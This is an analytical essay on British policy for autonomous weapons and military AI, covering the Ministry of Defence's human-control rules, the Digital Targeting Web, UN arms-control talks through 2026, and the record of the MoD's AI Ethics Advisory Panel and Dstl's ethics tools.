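The UK says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. It defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that operates without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. That definition can exclude some existing British missiles that, as armed forces minister Al Carns said in May 2026, "can fly forward and identify targets and strike them". To check the UK's claim, an outsider would need to know how officers set a missile's limits and whether those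 limits were tight enough, not just how the missile behaves. The 2022 policy contains no maximum area or search time.

Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states restrict the kinds of target autonomous weapons can attack and the duration, area and scale of their use. These restrictions matter because the information available to the officer who launches the weapon becomes outdated. For example, a square that was empty at launch may contain refugees an hour later.

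Preset limits also fail if the weapon can no longer detect whether it is within them. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the newspaper that the Latvian military was discussing a theory that the drones had been heading for a Russian oil facility and, perhaps confused by jamming, locked on to the Latvian one by themselves. If that theory is right, the jamming led the drones to strike outside their geographic limit, though they still hit the permitted type of target.

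The Digital Targeting Web, the Ministry of Defence's network of sensors and weapons, is designed to keep people in the process, which raises a different problem. *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes it as a broad framework for many separate targeting capabilities rather than a single system. In its *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, the ministry promises to combine data from many sources in near real time and to support automation and machine learning. Its stated aims are accuracy, precision, speed and resilience.

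A separate POST briefing on the Web gives a hypothetical example in which a Navy ship detects enemy drones approaching a British base on an island and destroys some of them. Data on the rest passes automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat. This arrangement is probably reassuring when the targets are drones approaching a military base.

When software has collected the data, classified the objects and ranked them, how much a human decision-maker can confirm depends on the time and information available. An officer with twenty minutes and access to the original images can disagree with the software, but an officer with ten seconds and a coloured symbol can do little except trust it. The ministry's 2022 policy warned that sorting and filtering the information that reaches decision-makers can complicate human control. The ministry has not published a minimum time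 for a decision, or a rule on what the decision-maker must be able to see.

American experience suggests the concern is practical. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* cites Bloomberg's reporting on the US strike on the school in Iran. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at the command responsible had relied too much on the AI in Maven, their targeting software. Palantir, which supplies Maven, has since added features that recheck the intelligence for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. These features may well help, but they are also software, and staff could come to rely on them too much as well.

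The network also complicates the policy's central test, which the ministry wrote for "weapons which identify, select and attack targets". In the Web, one system may identify a target, another may recommend it and a third may fire. A team that assessed each part separately could conclude that none of them was such a weapon. The parts will often come from different companies. Computer Weekly reported that the Army's Project Asgard will draw mainly on a purchasing framework whose suppliers include Oracle, BT, Faculty AI and Deloitte. The ministry's principle of responsibility covers mixed systems from several suppliers, so it is sensible to read the test as applying to the whole chain. The ministry would remove the doubt by stating this explicitly.

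RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* recommends changes in culture, procedure and the delegation of authority so that forces can strike quickly and at scale, together with robust legal and ethical safeguards. These aims are in tension, because delegating authority to a more junior officer speeds up a strike but may also give the decision to someone with less time, less legal advice and less standing to refuse.

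### Taking the human out of the loop

The pressure to relax the policy became public at the end of May 2026, in the same Financial Times report by Charles Clover. The report said some officials wanted human involvement in targeting to be optional. Speaking after a drone industry summit in Riga, Carns said there must always be a human in the loop, and then added that "you must have the ability to take the human out of the loop". He argued that Britain's adversaries would not care about having a human in the loop, and insisted that his position was consistent with government policy.

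The wording of the 2022 policy gave Carns a good case. It contains no requirement that humans always choose targets, although Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described officials as considering lifting one. The policy has always allowed people to set limits and let the weapon select a target within them. If Carns meant only this, he was describing the existing rule more bluntly than the ministry normally does.

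Allowing weapons to operate without human involvement in exceptional circumstances would contradict the government's 2024 submission to the UN, which said that no state should develop or deploy weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement. The legal obstacles are smaller than the political ones. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific UK commitment explicitly bans removing humans from targeting decisions, although doing so could put significant pressure on the law governing responsibility and civilian protection.

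The argument about adversaries is strongest for defence against fast or massed attacks, where waiting for a human decision may mean losing the ship or base. It is much weaker for a drone searching for human targets in a town. British forces must obey the law even if an enemy does not. In February 2026, the government began a review of how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous military systems, saying that the rules needed updating for the current threat.

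### Britain's record at the United Nations

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or needlessly cruel effects. States add protocols to it for particular weapons. The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so a single government can block one. In Annex C, the ministry calls the convention's expert group on autonomous weapons its "primary avenue" for discussing them.

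Britain submitted working papers there in 2018 and 2020 on human control throughout a weapon's life. In March 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles on preventing autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot comply with IHL, and in May it joined 51 other states in a statement that the law already automatically prohibits some weapons. That November it joined the consensus for a stronger mandate, under which the group would draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The next month it voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions.

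The campaign group Drone Wars UK said in *MoD AI projects list shows UK is developing technology* (2023) that Britain had consistently declined to support UN proposals for a ban. That is compatible with the votes and the draft articles. Britain has supported talks and stating that weapons that break existing law are unlawful, but it has resisted prohibiting new categories of weapon.

By 2026 this middle position had become harder to hold. More than 70 states supported using the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a legally binding instrument in August. Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) reported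 that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the CCW committee, suggested finishing the talks by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a further UN resolution (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

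The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ran past its deadline into the early hours of 21 November. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the two countries weakened the text, and that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" even after the majority had given up the promise of a treaty. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its legal status open and dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

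Løvold does not mention Britain's part in these exchanges, so his account doesn't show whether it pushed for the stronger text. The outcome still shows a weakness in the British approach. In 2024 the ministry defended its refusal to define autonomous weapons partly by citing Russia's conduct, yet its preferred forum lets Russia veto the norms Britain says it wants. If Britain is serious about those norms, it will also need to develop them with willing states, whether or not the result is a treaty. Wes Streeting, the Defence Secretary, appears to have made no public statement on autonomous weapons as of December 2026.

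## Ethical advice from the expert panel and Dstl

When the UK Ministry of Defence published its position on autonomous weapons in 2022, it already had an AI Ethics Advisory Panel of outside experts, officials and officers. One of the experts was Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, the campaign group that brought "meaningful human control" into the debate. But the ministry stated in the same document that the panel had taken no part in making policy on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety.

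Ethics advisers can help officials draft principles, scrutinise decisions by asking why officials approved a project and whether they should have, and give engineers practical help with the system they are building. The ministry set up the panel for drafting and scrutiny. Its members helped draft the principles and later commented on how to put them into practice, but they had neither the time nor the authority to scrutinise many decisions. Much of the practical help for engineers has come from Dstl.

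### The panel's members and powers

In its terms of reference for the panel, the Ministry of Defence (2020) promised "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" on everything from principles to governance. The panel would not be a formal board or have the authority to make decisions. The Permanent Secretary would chair it and also be responsible for advising ministers on AI ethics, so the experts' views would reach ministers through the chair. Members could speak publicly about military AI in general but could not disclose the panel's discussions.

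Stephen Lovegrove, then Permanent Secretary, chaired the first meeting in March 2021, and the Second Permanent Secretary, Laurence Lee, had taken over by October. The experts therefore had direct access to the official in charge of AI ethics, but he also ran the meetings at which they criticised his policy, and the ministry chose who attended.

The panel had 15 members in June 2022. Five, including Lee, were defence officials or officers. The other ten included:

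- Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute;
- Dapo Akande, director of the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict;
- David Whetham, professor of ethics and the military profession at King's College London;
- Nick Colosimo, an engineer at the arms company BAE Systems.

Under the terms of reference, members were expected to give about two hours each a quarter. The panel met 11 times between March 2021 and December 2025, and twice went more than nine months without a meeting. Meetings lasted an hour and a half to two hours, for a total of roughly 20 hours of discussion in almost five years. According to Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (2023), Taddeo told a House of Lords committee in April 2023 that the members arrived prepared but "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues.

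### What the members changed

The panel's best-documented contribution is to the five ethical principles. Its first two meetings dealt largely with drafts of them, and the ministry says the panel played a "crucial role". Taddeo described a more modest role, telling the Lords that members had so far only received drafts and given feedback. Outsiders can't tell which words came from the panel without seeing those drafts.

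The members' influence is easier to trace on openness. Under the terms of reference, the ministry would keep minutes but not publish them. Taddeo said that members raised transparency "whenever we meet". Drone Wars UK obtained the papers of the first five meetings through a freedom of information request and published them in August 2023 in *Military AI: MoD's timid approach to challenging ethical issues will not be enough to prevent harm* (2023). The next month, with a Lords inquiry also under way, the ministry agreed to publish future minutes, and it did. The members had rightly raised the issue for two years, but the ministry agreed only once Parliament and campaigners were asking too.

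The change was also incomplete. The ministry promised in 2020 to publish members' conflicts of interest, but in May 2024 it was still planning to collect them. In 2023 it suggested an annual transparency report. Its web page for the panel has the terms of reference, membership and minutes, but no such report.

The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) show that members also discussed workshops with three project teams, which were using AI for surveillance and reconnaissance, for command and control, and to predict where service personnel would be posted next. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which helped run the workshops, found that all three teams took the ethical risks very seriously but needed more guidance on when and how to consider them. Panel members thought workshops guarded against "ethics washing" better than checklists alone. They also urged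 the ministry to keep managing risk when a project changes hands, for example when developers pass a system to its users.

JSP 936, which followed in 2024, contains such a duty. The timing is consistent with the panel having helped, though the ministry may have been planning the rule anyway. The panel played a smaller part in the rulebook's final text. The ministry presented it to the panel in May 2024, after publishing it internally, and told members it wanted advice on carrying it out "rather than taking feedback on the text".

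At the same meeting, officials asked how to buy AI quickly. The ministry expected that the forces might soon use their fast process for urgent equipment to buy it. The minutes record advice that trust comes from reliability, explainability and predictability. Buying quickly leaves less time for testing, so the ministry will know less about how predictable a system is and may need one that is easier to explain. It would be "questionable" to give up robustness and reliability for speed.

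This was good advice, and it exposes a difficulty in the ministry's rules. JSP 936 relies on tests where engineers can't explain a learned system, while the panel suggested relying on explanation when there is little time for tests. A learned system bought in an emergency may be neither explainable nor adequately tested. This is now a practical problem because Taskforce RAID can bypass some of the usual approvals.

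The members seem to have had the least effect on international rules. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Record of Decisions* (2022) includes Moyes's argument that setting norms would give industry more certainty and could bring Britain a geopolitical advantage. One member thought the British position on autonomous weapons was cautious and therefore not world-leading. At the panel's last known meeting, in December 2025, members still had much the same complaint, calling it a missed opportunity that the Strategic Defence Review had not sufficiently recognised the ministry's responsibility for shaping the law and norms on military AI.

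### Whether the panel should have had a veto

Drone Wars UK argues that an advisory panel leaves ethical decisions with "the same people who are responsible for winning battles". It objected in particular to Whetham's remark at the July 2022 meeting that principles "couldn't be seen as obstacles". The group replied that principles are pointless if they never obstruct anything.

Whetham's remark can reasonably be read to mean that engineers will avoid an ethics process they regard as a nuisance. But Drone Wars UK is right about the hard cases. An ethical principle sometimes requires stopping a project that its sponsors want, and someone must have the power to stop it.

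Taddeo, a member of the panel, made a similar point when she told the Lords that it was a step in the right direction but that she hoped nobody would think it enough. She wanted other bodies to have "a stick", meaning the power to veto or review operations. She also gave the panel a method that an ethics board with more authority could use to decide, based on the size of a project's risks, how far the project must satisfy each ethical requirement. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) describe this as a useful vision that officials were considering. JSP 936 ties approval to the level of risk, as Taddeo proposed, but officials and ministers give that approval.

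The panel had discussed its future in July 2022 and broadly preferred to remain an informal "community of expertise". Members thought this protected their independence and allowed open discussion. They also noted that if they had formal policy-making powers, they would have to declare interests in companies they were associated with. That is an odd reason to stay informal, since the terms of reference already required them to disclose conflicts of interest.

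I think a veto for this panel would have been a mistake. Ministers, unlike invited academics, answer to Parliament for military decisions. A board that could block a weapon would also need access to secret papers, legal advice and far more time than two hours a quarter. Officials might be less frank with people who could stop their projects.

The ministry could have given the panel's members more influence without giving them a veto. It could have shown them the riskiest projects before approval, published their advice, and required the Second Permanent Secretary to explain any decision to reject it. Without such measures, insiders can improve a policy only when the ministry already wants to listen. The ministry could go on calling the panel "a key component" of its commitment to safe and responsible AI whether or not it took the advice.

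### Dstl's help for engineers

Dstl's work starts from the problem engineers face in turning a phrase such as "appropriately understood" into a design. It supports research on this at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, where Taddeo was Dstl Ethics Fellow. In April 2023 Taddeo presented the panel with a method for interpreting the principles, based on research Dstl had commissioned. Dstl and the institute also work together through the Defence Centre for AI Research. For a wider readership, Dstl has produced a "Biscuit Book" on assurance, a short introduction to the evidence people need before they can trust an AI system.

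The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe an early version of the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, which a Dstl specialist presented to the panel. Every team begins with a quick assessment of benefits, risks and safeguards, using a five-question template, question sheets on the principles and a library of past cases. If the ethical risk is medium or higher, the team consults specialists and the people affected. High or very high risks also need approval from someone more senior, with help from ethics experts. The team keeps a log of the risks and what it has done about them.

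Panel members asked who would update the log and where the ministry would find the experts. Defence organisations did report a staff shortage a year later.

Dstl also paid for a set of AI ethics cards for developers. It put the contract out to tender in spring 2024, and a King's College London team led by Whetham won it, working with the firm Compass Ethics. Whetham had earlier helped produce playing cards on military ethics, available in 12 languages. The minutes describe a competitive selection, and nothing suggests it was improper. But Whetham then presented the product to a panel on which he sat, and Taddeo's fellowship also carried Dstl's name. The ministry should have published the members' interests, as it had promised, so that outsiders could judge such ties.

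The cards are organised as a tree, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025). The roots are the armed services' values, the stem is the AI principles, the leaves are questions about putting a principle into practice, and the fruit are case studies. A code on the card links to further material.

In January 2024, Peter Lee, a panel member from the University of Portsmouth, described a project in which researchers at four universities were developing a drone system to help front-line medics decide whom to treat in the first ten minutes after an injury. A team on a project like this might draw a leaf card on the principle of understanding, with a question such as "How will the user know when the system is wrong?"

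The medic may be treating someone else 50 metres away and unable to look at the casualty, which is why the drone is useful. But if the screen shows only a ranking, the medic can't tell whether the third casualty is stable or the drone lost its signal two minutes ago. So the engineers might add the age of each reading, a warning when data is missing and a simple way to overrule the ranking. They would also have to avoid showing so much that the medic stops reading, a danger Lee raised with the panel. They would then test the screen with medics under pressure, since tired people tend to accept a machine's output.

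A question on the cards can prompt a team to change a design while changes are still cheap, but it can't ensure that the team answers honestly or that a manager pays for the extra test. The panel warned that the cards must not become a box-ticking exercise. To avoid that, someone with the power to send the team back to do more work must read the answers.

### Advice on extreme risks

A week after the Defence AI Strategy came out in June 2022, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a response, *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, written with researchers from two other institutes. Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues welcomed the ministry's promise to consider "extreme and even existential risks", but could not see how it would recognise them in practice. They offered to help the ministry and advised it to set up a separate advisory panel on catastrophic risks from AI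 in defence, because spotting such risks takes different expertise from managing immediate ones.

They also recommended the "three lines" model of risk management, which companies use. One group of staff owns and manages the risks, another oversees them, and a third independently checks that the first two are doing their jobs. They suggested building on the ethics panel to strengthen external accountability in that third role. The panel could not fill the role as the ministry had designed it, because its chair was also the official who oversaw AI ethics.

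The ministry does not appear to have created the extreme-risks panel, and none of the ethics panel's published minutes mentions one. The ethics panel still touched on the subject. A secondee from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk attended in July 2022. In May 2024 the Submarine Delivery Agency restated the commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control at all times. The February 2025 meeting was mostly about AI agents, which pursue goals with some independence, and Colosimo told members that "unbounded agency would create unbounded risk". Occasional sessions like these are useful, but they did not give anyone the continuing job of looking for and ranking catastrophic risks.

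### The end of the panel

The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record the panel's eleventh meeting, on 3 December 2025. Tim Dafforn, the ministry's Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired it as a stand-in, and officials had still to confirm a future chair. Officials wanted to update the responsible AI policy. Members asked them to cover AI agents, consider the ethical risks of not using AI, and give people real ways to disagree with a machine.

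Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute then spoke about software that helps commanders choose targets. Blanchard mainly argued that a false output does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, so safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge the software. Members of the panel, which had no part in the 2022 weapons policy, added that AI used long before a targeting decision can shape it without anyone noticing. They also said the forces should be able to trace where they had used AI and who had checked it.

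Members asked for more frequent meetings, and officials promised a plan for holding them regularly. The ministry does not appear to have published minutes of any later meeting. In autumn 2026 Drone Wars UK reported that the ministry had replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, and commented that experts were apparently "being preferred to ethics".

The new name alone doesn't establish that, because the old panel included AI engineers and the new group could include ethicists. The group's membership, powers and rules on publishing minutes will matter more, but the ministry does not appear to have made any of them public. There was also no public sign by mid-November 2026 that the group had met.
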